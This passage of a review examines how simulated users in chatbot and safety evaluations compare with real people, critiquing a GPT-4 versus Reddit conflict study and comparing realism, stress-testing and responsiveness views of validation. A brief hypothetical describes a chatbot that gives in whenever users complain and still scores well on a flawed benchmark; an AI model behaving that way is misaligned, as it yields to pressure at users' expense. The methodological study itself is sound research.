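The same model also wrote every speaker in a dialogue, and whether they would make up was settled from the start. Neither speaker could surprise the other, lose patience unexpectedly or stop replying. That might be another reason for the regular alternation, but the study had no dialogues in which separate models answered each other, so it cannot distinguish this effect from the effect of the prompt.

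### The Reddit threads came from two different collections

The Reddit side of the comparison also has problems. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil matched every derailed thread with a civil thread under the same post. Tan and colleagues matched every argument that won a delta with a similar argument under the same post that did not. Both teams did this so that a program could not succeed just by recognising the topic. D'Costa and colleagues gave up this control when they compared the attacks from one collection with the deltas from the other, so any difference between the collections could look like a difference between destructive and constructive arguments.

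The collections differ in date, for example. The delta threads are from January 2013 to August 2015, while Tran and colleagues date the threads with attacks to 2015–2017. Donald Trump announced his first successful presidential campaign in June 2015, so most discussions of his candidacy and presidency could only have come from the collection with the attacks. Only one topic, "Race and Donald Trump", significantly predicted the outcome, and 67% of its 2,300 threads were destructive. The dates alone would produce a link between Trump and destructive threads, though people may well have been ruder about him than about other topics.

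The original researchers also chose their threads by different rules. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil included a removed comment only if its writer had already taken part in the conversation, so every derailed thread contains someone who came back, whereas a delta can go to someone who comments only once. Long exchanges hardly ever led to a delta. In the 129 cases where a challenger replied to the original poster six or more times, nobody won one.

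Tan and colleagues left out arguments whose opening reply had fewer than 50 words, to avoid simple questions. In the remaining pairs, the longer argument won about 60% of the time when they counted only the words in the opening reply, and 66% when they counted everything the challenger wrote. The constructive threads therefore probably contained unusually long comments.

The number of threads raises a further doubt. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's 6,842 threads come in pairs, so about 3,421 derailed and the rest stayed civil. Tan and colleagues' data contain 4,263 pairs, each with one argument that won a delta. Together, the two datasets have 7,684 threads that fit the definitions of destructive and constructive. D'Costa and colleagues analysed 12,630, at least 4,946 more than the definitions allow.

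The most likely explanation is that D'Costa and colleagues included both halves of the pairs. The two collections contain 15,368 threads in total, eight more than the 15,360 the researchers report starting with. In their appendix, they also wrongly describe the first collection as containing only threads that end in personal attacks. They may therefore have labelled thousands of civil threads as destructive. It is less clear how they treated the arguments that failed to win a delta, because they describe separating those from the successful ones.

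If the labels followed the collections, the program was learning to tell the collections apart. A program that recognised every real attack and every real delta, and guessed on the other threads, would then be right only about 80% of the time. To reach 0.88, it would also need to pick up on other differences between the collections.

The score is also surprisingly high compared with earlier work. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's own program reached an F1 of 0.68 on the matched ChangeMyView threads, though its task was harder because it had to predict the hostile comment before it appeared. D'Costa and colleagues used complete conversations and do not mention removing the comment that settled the outcome. Their example of a constructive thread ends with the original poster writing that the other user has "officially Changed My View", which makes the thread much easier to classify.

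### How the length of a comment changed its turn-taking score

People on Reddit usually write one comment and wait for a reply. But D'Costa and colleagues split long comments into 50-word messages, so each long comment became several consecutive messages from one person, which lowers the turn-taking index.

Suppose two people take turns writing four comments in total, each 40 words long. The comments are too short to cut, so the four turns make four messages, and the index is (4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 1. If each comment is 200 words long instead, it becomes four messages. The four turns now make 16 messages, and the index falls to (4 − 1) / (16 − 1) = 0.2, even though the two people took turns just as regularly.

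Splitting comments into several messages also affects equality. If two people send two comments each, the first writing 200 words per comment and the second 40, the Gini coefficient for messages should be 0. After the split, the first has eight messages and the second has two, and the coefficient is 0.3. The table shows four alternating comments by two people, A and B.

| Length of the comments | Messages after the cut | Turn-taking index before and after | Gini coefficient for messages before and after |
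|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 words | 4 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| All 100 words | 8 | 1 and 0.43 | 0 and 0 |
| All 200 words | 16 | 1 and 0.20 | 0 and 0 |
| A writes 200 words, B writes 40 | 10 | 1 and 0.33 | 0 and 0.30 |

The Reddit examples in the paper show the same thing. In the destructive thread, four people argue about putting their feet on seats. The speaker changes after every comment, and only one comment is longer than 50 words. In the constructive thread, two people discuss election spending and also alternate perfectly, but one of their comments is about 170 words long. Both threads score 1 before the cut. After it, the destructive thread scores 0.8 (4/5) and the constructive thread scores 0.43 (3/7). Comment length accounts for the entire gap between these excerpts. The paper doesn't include the full threads, whose scores may be different.

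This could explain why turn-taking went with destructive outcomes. If the constructive threads had longer comments, as Tan and colleagues' selection rules would suggest, splitting the comments would lower those threads' index. Without the splitting, the index might have varied almost as little on Reddit as it did in the GPT-4 dialogues. The *Worked Example* in the documentation for the Team Communication Toolkit, the software the researchers used, warns that the index is always 1 if the software merges consecutive messages by the same person. Merging would rejoin the split comments, but it would also combine separate comments that someone posted in a row.

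Splitting comments could also have distorted the time between messages. If the pieces of a comment kept the original timestamp, the gaps between them were zero. Four 40-word comments posted an hour apart have an average gap of one hour, but four 200-word comments posted at the same intervals would have 12 additional gaps of zero, lowering the average to 12 minutes. Longer comments would then look like faster replies, and D'Costa and colleagues found that shorter gaps went with constructive outcomes.

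The cut's effect on equality is harder to determine because it depends on who wrote the long comments. Some constructive threads could also have been single comments. Tan and colleagues leave the original poster's delta comment out of the exchange that earned it, so an argument that succeeded at the first attempt contains only one person's writing. Cutting a single 200-word comment produces four messages by one speaker, with a turn-taking index of 0. According to the Team Communication Toolkit's *Gini Coefficient* page, the software ignores anyone who doesn't write, so the Gini coefficient is also 0, the score for perfect equality. Such threads would make a low index and a low Gini coefficient both look constructive, as in the results. But the example about election spending keeps the delta comment, so it is unclear how many single-comment threads there were, if any.

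The collections may also differ in the number of speakers. An exchange that wins a delta is mainly between the original poster and one challenger, while several people can join a thread that derails, like the four who argued about feet on seats. The highest possible Gini coefficient rises with the number of speakers, so if the derailed threads have more speakers, they can reach higher values.

### Whether balancing the data solved the problem

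D'Costa and colleagues realised that the two collections might differ in ways unrelated to conflict, so they tried to balance conversation length, words per message, characters per message, and the score each message received from Reddit users' votes. For each characteristic, they kept all the conversations from the smaller group and randomly drew the same number from the larger one.

As described, this procedure equalizes the number of threads in each group but not their other features, such as comment length. Suppose there were 6,000 destructive threads averaging 40 words per comment and 8,000 constructive threads averaging 200. A random sample of 6,000 constructive threads would still average about 200 words per comment. To balance comment length, the researchers would have had to select threads with similar comment lengths from both groups.

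They may have done so and described it badly. But even perfect matching on these four characteristics would not have solved the problem if they matched the messages after cutting them. For example, a thread of 16 alternating 50-word comments and a thread of four alternating 200-word comments both have 16 messages of 50 words after the cut. They match exactly in conversation length and words per message, yet their turn-taking indices are 1 and 0.2. The appendix describes the cut before the balancing, which suggests that the researchers worked in that order.

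The groups may also still have differed in length. The student assistants labelled a random sample of 58 threads from the collection with attacks and 63 from the collection with deltas. The threads with attacks averaged 9.8 messages, and those with deltas averaged 5.7. If the researchers drew the sample after balancing the data, the balancing had not made the conversations equally long. If they drew it before, the averages show how large the original difference was.

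The link between turn-taking and destructive outcomes on Reddit may therefore be mostly a link between short comments and destructive outcomes. That link could still be informative, since someone who writes 200 words to a stranger may be trying harder to persuade them than someone who writes a single line, and Tan and colleagues found that longer arguments persuade more often. But if a simulated user failed to reproduce the Reddit pattern, the problem would be the length of its messages, and changing who speaks when would not fix it.

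D'Costa and colleagues could test this explanation with their existing data by calculating the index from whole comments and comparing derailed threads only with the civil threads that Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil matched to them. If turn-taking still predicted the outcome, the Reddit result would be much more convincing.

### Limits and later work

The clearest finding about GPT-4, which does not depend on the classifier, is that with this prompt it wrote short, orderly exchanges in which the speakers alternated. The real Reddit threads were less regular, with some users writing far more than others and people joining partway through. The GPT-4 dialogues contain hardly any uneven participation, so studying them alone would not show how it relates to conflict.

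D'Costa and colleagues write that their results "may reveal a limitation" in how well language models capture realistic conflict, which they link to an earlier observation that generated conversations are too formal. They note that they studied only two settings and that ChangeMyView has its own rules about how to argue, so people at work or at home may behave differently. Text also leaves out tone of voice, facial expressions and the choice not to answer, which can itself express conflict. The researchers treated content and expression as largely separate, but they acknowledge that a sensitive topic can change how people speak.

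The two sets of conversations would be hard to compare even without these problems. GPT-4 wrote about friends, families and teams, while the Reddit users were mostly strangers who had chosen to debate an opinion. A constructive outcome on Reddit meant somebody changed their mind, but in the GPT-4 dialogues it meant the model had followed an instruction to calm the conflict down. A feature could therefore matter in only one set because the situations differ, regardless of who wrote the conversations.

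The study did not test the kind of simulated user that safety evaluations rely on. No model had to respond to another model's unexpected reply, and none of the conversations was between a user and an assistant. The study also tested only GPT-4, which is now three years old. Later models might write less regular dialogues, or they might alternate turns just as strictly given the same prompt.

No one seems to have independently replicated the study. The closest follow-up is a case study of conflict escalation in real and synthetic data, which the paper *team_comm_tools* uses to demonstrate the software behind the features. Other researchers have since compared people with language-model agents in disputes, including in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025).

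## Three views of what a simulated user must get right

D'Costa and colleagues' GPT-4 dialogues lacked the uneven participation of real disputes. Whether this would spoil a safety evaluation depends on what the evaluation needs from its simulated user, and researchers disagree about that. Some want simulated conversations to resemble real ones. Others treat the simulated user as a testing instrument, which can be quite artificial as long as it finds failures or ranks models correctly. A third group cares most about responsiveness, which is whether a simulated user reacts to changes in the chatbot's behaviour as real users do.

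### The case for likeness

A robot that works well in a computer simulation may fail in a real room, which roboticists call the Sim2Real gap. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, argue that simulated users create the same problem. A chatbot that does well with a simulated user may still do badly with people, because they may share information, react to mistakes and judge success differently from the simulator.

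In one of their examples, a simulated customer who wants to return something gives a full name, email address, order number and date in the first message. A real customer is more likely to ask for help with a return "under Sarah", so the chatbot has to find out which Sarah and which order. If the chatbot is bad at asking questions, only the real customer will expose the weakness. Zhou and colleagues call the simulated version an "easy mode", and the chatbot did succeed more often with most of the general-purpose simulators they tested than with people. The equivalent in a safety test might be a simulated user who states a suicidal plan in the first message, when a real person might only hint at one.

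*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* separates two kinds of validity. An evaluation has concurrent validity if its scores agree with scores from real conversations, and this is often all that researchers check. It has content validity if the simulated conversations themselves reflect how people talk to chatbots, which correct scores alone don't establish.

That could be a mistake. Suppose the simulated users in a benchmark never complain. The benchmark might still rank five chatbots that handle complaints equally well in the same order as tests with real people do, which would give it excellent concurrent validity. A developer then releases a sixth chatbot that gives in whenever a user complains. Since no simulated user complains, the new chatbot gets a good score.

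The researchers also object to judging realism one conversation at a time. Each of 100 simulated users might thank the chatbot believably, but if only 10 in 100 real users say thank you, the simulated users are unrealistic as a group. The researchers therefore give simulated users the same tasks as real ones and compare the two sets of conversations on eight traits, including the users' goals, feedback, emotions, and spelling and grammar mistakes.

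It is hard to decide how closely a simulated user must resemble a real one. Real users differ in language, expertise and patience, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, and no simulator will match people in every way. Many researchers use believability as a shortcut. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers on social simulation used it as their main form of validation. But a believable simulated person may still poorly predict what real people would do in an untested situation.

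Measures of likeness can also miss the timing of a reaction. Zhou and colleagues measure how users react to errors by counting things like accusatory language in all the user's messages, not just those that follow an error. A simulated user could therefore score well by getting angry as often as people do, but at the wrong moments, a limit they acknowledge.

### The case for treating the simulated user as an instrument

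People who treat simulated users as instruments argue that a test needs only the kinds of likeness that affect its result. Crash tests are a similar case. Car makers crash cars into walls, although few drivers ever do, and the dummy needs realistic weight and joints but doesn't need to be able to drive.

SIM-VAIL uses Petri to simulate people with psychiatric vulnerabilities. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) write that they designed the profiles "to stress-test chatbot responses" and not to reproduce the full variety of real patients, and that the simulated users are not "digital twins" of patients. They aim to compare chatbots under controlled conditions, not to predict what will happen to a particular person.

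A stress test can find rare problems that a representative sample would miss. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a manic user who wants help emptying a savings account, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none. A tester who wants to know how a chatbot handles that user has to create the situation on purpose.

Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor". This makes sense for the kinds of failure they found, since real patients are more varied than the profiles and could bring out others. But the simulated users had instructions to draw out safety failures, so chatbots might fail much more often in the test than with patients. A stress test therefore can't establish a minimum failure rate per conversation, although the researchers discuss such a risk floor across millions of users.

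They also checked for realism by asking clinicians to rate the simulated users' messages, and they cite the generally high ratings as support for their method. Even a simulated user that serves as a testing tool needs to resemble real users somewhat, because a failure matters less if only a message that no person would send can trigger it.

*SimulatorArena* applies the argument to ranking. It measures how closely a simulator's messages resemble those of real users and, separately, how well the resulting chatbot ratings agree with human ratings. The researchers chose their best simulators by agreement with human ratings, and because of that agreement they call simulation a practical alternative to human evaluation. Suppose people rate three chatbots 8, 7 and 5 out of 10, and conversations with simulated users lead to scores of 9.5, 9 and 8. The simulated scores are all too high, but they put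 the chatbots in the same order, so a developer could still use them to choose the best one.

Some differences between real and simulated users seem harmless. Copying people's writing style alone did little to improve agreement with human ratings, which the researchers take as a sign that modern models cope well with superficial variation in language. But detailed user profiles improved both likeness and agreement, so the study doesn't show that evaluators can ignore likeness, only that likeness and agreement don't always improve together. In the document-writing task, the fullest profiles produced the best agreement, even though adding detail made the simulator worse at following instructions about how to interact.

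*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) makes a similar separation for customer service. It scores how realistic the simulated users are and, separately, whether they expose weaknesses in a chatbot that stays the same throughout.

### The case for responsiveness

A simulator can accurately predict what people usually say and still be wrong about what would change their minds. Suppose people rate their support for a climate policy at 50 out of 100 on average, or 56 after reading a persuasive message. The table shows two simulators meant to reproduce these results.

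| | Without the message | With the message | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 56 | +6 |
| Simulator A | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Simulator B | 52 | 52 | 0 |

Simulator B's answers are closer to people's in both cases, but anyone who chose it for that reason would wrongly conclude that the message has no effect. Simulator A reproduces the effect exactly.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how often realism and accuracy about effects go together. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries did either no exercise or one of 11 climate-related exercises, such as writing a letter to a future generation. Three language models received each person's profile and predicted their beliefs, their support for climate policies and how much effort they would put into a task that led to real trees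 being planted.

The language models' predictions of individual answers were off by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, 1.07 times the error of two standard regression models trained on human answers. But the language models' estimates of how much the exercises changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, 2.10 times the regressions' error. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10, so how well the models predicted answers in a country was almost no guide to how well they estimated effects there.

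When Li and Ji gave the models answers from similar real people, the predicted answers became more realistic, but the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. This was partly because the models linked belief and action too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and doing the tree-planting task was 0.11 among people and 0.39 in one model's answers.

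This is only indirect evidence about simulated users in conversations. The models were small and fairly old, the subject was always climate, and the participants answered surveys instead of talking to anyone. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Models reproduced the direction of several effects from a survey experiment, although some were more responsive than others. Both papers recommend using simulated effects to decide which ideas to test on people, not to replace those tests.

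Reactions probably matter even more in a conversation, because each one affects what the chatbot says next. Suppose real users push back after 30% of corrections and 10% of agreements, while simulated users push back after 20% of both. If a chatbot corrects and agrees equally often, both groups push back 20% of the time, so the simulation looks accurate. But a chatbot that always corrects would face less pushback in the test than in real use, and one that always agrees would face more. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked for this kind of mismatch and found it in some simulators but not others.

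### When the simulated user becomes someone else

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, also found that a simulated user can become a different kind of person depending on which chatbot it talks to, which affects comparisons between chatbots. They call this user drift. A simulated user typically starts with a short description, such as "a 30-year-old man", and the language model fills in the rest during the conversation. The model may start to play a serious athlete if a health-coaching chatbot discusses exercise in technical terms, but someone who rarely exercises if another chatbot keeps to general advice.

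Suppose athletes rate both coaches 6 out of 10 and casual exercisers rate both 8. If 80% of the technical coach's simulated users become athletes, its average rating is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4. If 20% of the general coach's simulated users become athletes, its average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6. The general coach appears better, even though the two coaches are equally good.

A randomised trial with people avoids this because random assignment gives both coaches a similar mix of users, and a person's athletic history doesn't depend on which coach they meet. In Lin and colleagues' notation, L stands for the traits in the description, X for all the user's traits and A for the chatbot. A trial averages over the same population, P(X | L), for both chatbots, while a simulation averages over P(X | A, L), which can differ between them.

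Lin and colleagues distinguish internal validity, which is whether the change in the chatbot caused the difference in results, from external validity, which is whether the results carry over to real people. Most work on simulated users concerns external validity, but user drift can undermine a comparison's internal validity before anyone asks whether its results carry over.

To detect drift, the researchers asked simulated users about traits that a conversation shouldn't change. In one test, a chatbot talked about a book or film positively or negatively, and the simulated users then answered questions about their race, citizenship and politics, and whether they had already heard of the book or film. For each question, the researchers added up the differences in each answer's share between the two conditions, then halved the total. If 60% say they had heard of the book after the positive conversation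 and 45% after the negative one, the "yes" and "no" shares each differ by 15 points, so the score is (15 + 15) / 2 = 15 percentage points. A small score can arise by chance, but most of the models drifted substantially in at least one test.

Specifying more of the user's traits in advance often reduced the drift, but adding region, income, education and marital status at first made it worse for several models in a survey test. Questions closely related to the topic worked better. The method hardly helped one model in the conversations about books and films. Lin and colleagues did not check the corrected results against real people, so the estimates may be more stable without being more accurate.

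A safety evaluation could have the same problem. A simulated user described only as "depressed" might become more seriously ill with a chatbot that asks about suicide than with one that changes the subject, so the more careful chatbot would face the harder test. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) warns of a related problem, in which simulators produce distorted or less varied conversations when the chatbot changes how it responds.

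### Different claims need different evidence

These views conflict less than they seem to, because evaluators make different kinds of claims. An evaluator might want to show that a failure is possible, estimate how often it happens, or find out which of two models is safer. Suppose two models are each tested with polite users and with insistent users who keep repeating a dangerous request.

| | Model A fails | Model B fails |
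|---|---|---|
| With polite users | 2% | 1% |
| With insistent users | 20% | 30% |
| In a test where half the users are insistent | 11% | 15.5% |
| In real use, if 5% of users are insistent | 2.9% | 2.45% |

The test correctly shows that both models can fail, even if insistent users are rare. But it greatly overestimates how often they would fail in real use because it contains too many insistent users. Estimating that rate requires a realistic mix of users. The test also ranks the models incorrectly, since Model A looks safer in the test but Model B would fail less often in real use.

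Rankings can still be correct when simulated users behave very unrealistically, as long as this affects every chatbot equally. If simulated users rate every chatbot one point too high, the order stays the same. The order becomes unreliable when the error depends on the chatbot, as it does with user drift or with the two models in the table.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction for simulated groups. Matching a group's overall behaviour may be enough to forecast that behaviour under familiar conditions, but it isn't enough to explain how individuals would respond to a new incentive. Zhou and colleagues also accept that simulated users are useful for broad comparisons, and suggest then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same.

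Some researchers already combine the approaches. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares simulated and real users on traits such as message length and on how their feedback changes after the chatbot makes a mistake. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes a project that collected conversations with good and deliberately bad shopping assistants, partly to test whether simulators would still work if the assistant changed.

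### Where the views still part

Turn-taking and equality may be poor measures of likeness in these evaluations, because a chatbot usually answers every message and never writes first. Someone who cares about likeness might still want the simulated user to write roughly as much as a real one. For responsiveness, it is more useful to check whether the simulated user writes more or less when the chatbot starts to argue or flatter.

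It is also unclear whether language models behave like people in a conflict, and scripted dialogues can't settle the question. If models escalate differently from people when they respond to each other, simulated users might be unsuitable for studying arguments but could still be useful for exposing particular failures.

The evidence on simulated users' reactions is mixed too. Huang's results suggest that an evaluator can't tell whether a simulator reacts as people do without testing that simulator.

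Even a large difference between simulated and real users might not change an evaluation's conclusions. Zhou and colleagues found that easier users can raise a customer service chatbot's success rate, while *SimulatorArena* found that simulated users can produce ratings fairly close to people's in maths tutoring and writing. Results from these settings don't settle whether unrealistic users would hide a safety failure or lead an evaluation to rank the wrong model first.

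## Turn-taking and equality when one speaker is a chatbot

In an ordinary chat, turn-taking and equality of participation are almost useless for checking whether a simulated user behaves like a real one. The user and the chatbot alternate until the user stops, so the format fixes both scores. Simulated users often differ from real ones in other ways, such as how much they write and when they leave.

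### Why the scores hardly vary

A conversation of five user messages and five answers has a turn-taking index of 1, and the Gini coefficient of its message counts is 0. If the user sends a sixth message and leaves before the answer arrives, the index is still 1 and the Gini coefficient rises only to about 0.05.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, confirmed this on 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 2023 collection in which most people were trying out and comparing chatbots. The conversations contain 1,498,473 user messages and the same number of answers, and the two counts match within every conversation. This match is guaranteed because the collection stores only complete exchanges, so any message that never got an answer would be missing from the data.

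A simulated user therefore matches people perfectly on turn-taking without imitating anything about them, and the scores can't predict how a conversation ends. The GPT-4 dialogues had this problem because the model generated speakers who alternated, whereas chat software requires them to alternate. Cutting long messages into 50-word pieces, as D'Costa and colleagues did, would make the index vary again, but only with message length.

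### What can still vary

Conversations in which the user and chatbot strictly alternate can still differ in message length, each side's share of the words, the number of turns, who ends the conversation, how often the user repeats a request, and how long each side takes to reply.

Simulated customers write much more than real ones in customer service conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares 4,000 real conversations with 1,000 simulated ones involving the same versions of a chatbot. The median amount of user text was 19 words for real customers and 111 for simulated ones. Real customers took a median of three turns, and almost a quarter wrote only once. Simulated customers took a median of six turns, and a quarter reached the limit of eight, so they might have continued longer without the limit.

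Real users also repeat themselves. In the human conversations that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses for comparison, a third of user messages only repeated information the user had already given. People revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, and models simply instructed to play a user revealed much more there. Someone who has to ask for the same thing three times may be losing patience, but this looks the same in a message count as asking three new questions. Some repeats may not appear in the record, because many chat windows have a button that requests a new answer without adding a user message.

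Delay is harder to simulate. A person notices when an answer takes a minute, but a language model receives only the text. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) therefore tells the model in its prompt that it "became frustrated due to the agent's prolonged time delay" and which of three levels of anger to express. This can test how a chatbot handles an angry customer, but it can't show how long a customer would wait before getting angry.

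### How simulated users compare with real ones

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* provides the most detailed comparison of these features, using a framework called realsim. The researchers collected about 1,000 real conversations in 16 subject areas, such as travel planning and mental health. In each conversation, the user spent at least four turns on a single task. A language model summarised each task in a sentence, and seven simulated users then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot.

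One of the seven was UserLM, a model trained on real user messages. The other six came from giving three general-purpose models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemma 3, two roles each. Each model was instructed to play "a human user" and, separately, a more specific person suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes.

The table shows the results for length, one of the eight traits the researchers compared. The last column is the average number of words divided by the average number of turns.

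| User | Turns | Words per conversation | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.01 | 150 | 21 |
| UserLM | 7.43 | 90 | 12 |
| Gemma 3, "a human user" | 4.32 | 309 | 72 |
| Gemma 3, specific person | 5.23 | 412 | 79 |
| GPT-4o-mini, "a human user" | 7.01 | 418 | 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, specific person | 6.34 | 524 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2, "a human user" | 5.03 | 659 | 131 |
| GPT-5.2, specific person | 7.01 | 2,102 | 300 |

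All six instructed models wrote at least twice as much as real users, although their prompt said that people tend to be lazy because typing takes effort. Giving a model a specific person to play made it write even more. UserLM wrote less than real users, partly because the researchers followed its developers' advice and rejected any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25.

The average turn counts overstate how closely the simulated users match real ones. The simulated users could not end a conversation before turn 4, and no simulation ran past turn 10, so their averages had to fall between 4 and 10. GPT-4o-mini playing "a human user" matched the real average of 7.01 exactly, but its long conversations were often in different subject areas from those of real users. Across the 16 subject areas, the correlation between its number of turns and that of real users was 0.18, compared with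 0.66 for UserLM. For GPT-5.2 playing a specific person, which also averaged 7.01 turns, the correlation was −0.28.

Simulated users also praised the chatbot much more often than real users did, expressed more joy and revealed more about their lives. On a scale of difference in feedback from 0 (an identical mix of feedback types) to 100 (no overlap), UserLM scored 6.7 and the instructed models scored between 25 and 45. On emotion, however, GPT-5.2 playing a specific person came closest to real users, with a score of 2.1, although it wrote 14 times as many words as they did.

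Some of the extra praise may have been deserved, because many of the real users were talking to weaker chatbots than GPT-4o-mini. Their conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The labels for complaints are less reliable than those for praise, because the researchers checked their labelling on a sample with few complaints. But *PRISM-X* (2026) found a difference in the same direction. On a 1-to-10 scale of how much users agreed with and validated the assistant, real users averaged 1.18 and simulated users 3.41.

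Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Real or Robotic?*, tested simulated users on a single turn. For each of 2,000 WildChat conversations, they showed a language model the user's first message and the chatbot's answer, and asked it to write the user's next message or end the conversation. They ran nine models with 46 usable prompts, then compared the simulated messages with the real ones on 21 measures of wording, grammar, meaning and style.

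The match was weak for all nine models, and the choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Ivey and colleagues also had 12 people attempt the task, who did better than the models on grammar but about the same on wording, meaning and style. People can't predict a stranger's next message very well either, so a low score doesn't show that a message is unlike what a person would write.

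The models did clearly worse at ending conversations. They continued between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time and predicted endings less accurately than chance. The human annotators beat chance and chose to stop in about half of the cases they answered. In a safety evaluation, a simulated user that hardly ever leaves will often reach a point in the conversation that many real users would not.

These models are old, and training on real messages seems to help. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that a model trained on human messages matched people's message lengths, spelling mistakes and decisions to stop more closely than models playing a role did. However, the realsim paper found that UserLM could still improve at choosing when to end conversations.

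### How a talkative simulator makes a conversation look equal

The Gini coefficient for words can still vary in a chat, but it can be misleading. Suppose the chatbot writes seven answers of 200 words in every conversation, for a total of 1,400 words, while the user's actual word counts come from the realsim results.

| User | User's words | Chatbot's words (assumed) | User's share | Gini coefficient for words |
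|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM | 90 | 1,400 | 6% | 0.44 |
| Real users | 150 | 1,400 | 10% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini, specific person | 524 | 1,400 | 27% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, specific person | 2,102 | 1,400 | 60% | 0.10 |

The conversation with GPT-5.2 looks the most equal only because the simulated user talks far too much. The user's share of the words is a more useful measure than the Gini coefficient because it shows who wrote more, in this case the user. The Gini coefficient is the same for a 60–40 split whether the user or the chatbot wrote the 60%.

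Chatbots may write longer answers to longer messages, which would narrow these gaps. But the chatbot would have to write about 19,600 words to bring GPT-5.2's share down to a real user's.

Inequality also means something different in a chatbot conversation. When one person writes 90% of the words in a group discussion, the others may have given up or had no chance to contribute, but a chatbot usually writes that much because someone asked a short question and wanted a long answer. On Reddit, less equal threads were more likely to end badly. If an evaluator applied that pattern to chatbots, the real conversations in the table would look more dangerous than the ones with GPT-5.2, regardless of what happened in them.

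### A test in two parts

Evaluators can replace the two scores with a test of whether simulated conversations have the same features as real ones and whether those features mean the same thing in both.

**Do the distributions match?** The simulated users should attempt the same tasks as real users, with the same chatbot. The evaluator then compares the whole distribution of each feature, since averages can hide differences. For conversation length, one way is to sort equal numbers of real and simulated conversations from shortest to longest, pair them in order, and average the differences in length. This average is called the Wasserstein distance. In the realsim results, GPT-4o-mini playing "a human user" had the same average number of turns as real users, but the distance was 0.91 turns, so its conversation lengths must have been distributed differently.

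Two groups of real conversations will also differ somewhat, so the evaluator needs to know how large a difference to expect. In *Screen Before You Serve*, a group of 226 real conversations on other topics had a median of 20 words of user text, almost the same as the 19 in the main group. The simulated customers' 111 words are therefore unlikely to be ordinary variation.

This test checks whether the same features predict the same outcomes in real and simulated conversations. The evaluator chooses an outcome, such as the user giving up, and identifies it in the same way in both sets. They fit a predictor on half of the real conversations, check it on the other half, and then apply it unchanged to the simulated ones. The simulated users pass if the predictor does about as well on their conversations as on the second half of the real ones, and if each feature raises or lowers the chance of the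 outcome in both sets alike.

This invented example shows why the second part is necessary.

| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 100 |
| User repeats a request | 30 | 30 |
| User gives up | 20 | 20 |
| User repeats a request and then gives up | 15 | 6 |

Simulated users repeat requests as often as real users do, and they give up as often, so they pass the first part. But half of the real users who repeat a request give up, whereas a fifth of simulated users give up whether or not they repeat one. A predictor trained on real users to treat repetition as a sign that a user will give up would therefore do no better than chance on simulated users.

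A simulated user might also fail the first part but pass the second. It might write five times too much but still write more when it is annoyed, as a real user might. Huang mentions a study by Kirk and colleagues that found similar slopes for participants and their simulated twins, where a slope is how much one measure changes with another. Whether passing only the second part is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

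D'Costa and colleagues trained a separate program on each set of conversations. Applying the program trained on Reddit conversations to the GPT-4 dialogues would have tested more directly whether the same signs had the same meaning in both sets, although GPT-4's instructions would still have determined the outcomes.

For the second part to be a fair test, the outcome has to come from the conversation rather than from the simulated user's prompt. If the prompt tells a simulated customer to be angry about a delay, for example, delay will predict anger perfectly, and the simulated user can pass for the wrong reason.

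Simulated conversations can also fail the test for the wrong reason. A predictor fitted on messages of about 20 words may make odd predictions about messages of 300 words because it was not fitted on any that long. Measuring each message's length relative to others in its own set would reduce this problem. A change of subject can also affect the predictions. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) note in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* that predictors of hostility often work poorly in a new setting even when people wrote all the messages. They got better results by also training the predictor on speech acts, which are what a message does, such as asking or thanking. An evaluator could test the predictor on a second group of real conversations to measure how much accuracy it loses without any simulation.

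A feature must also vary to be worth testing, and the turn-taking index doesn't vary in ordinary chat. The number of messages is more promising. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people used a chatbot for a navigation task, and those who succeeded sent 1.83 more messages on average than those who failed. Average message length made no significant difference. Simulated users doing the same task should show both results.

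### Which human conversations to use

An evaluator could compare simulated users either with people arguing with each other or with people talking to chatbots. Arguments between people are better understood, and researchers have large collections of them with clear outcomes, such as a personal attack. But people behave differently with chatbots.

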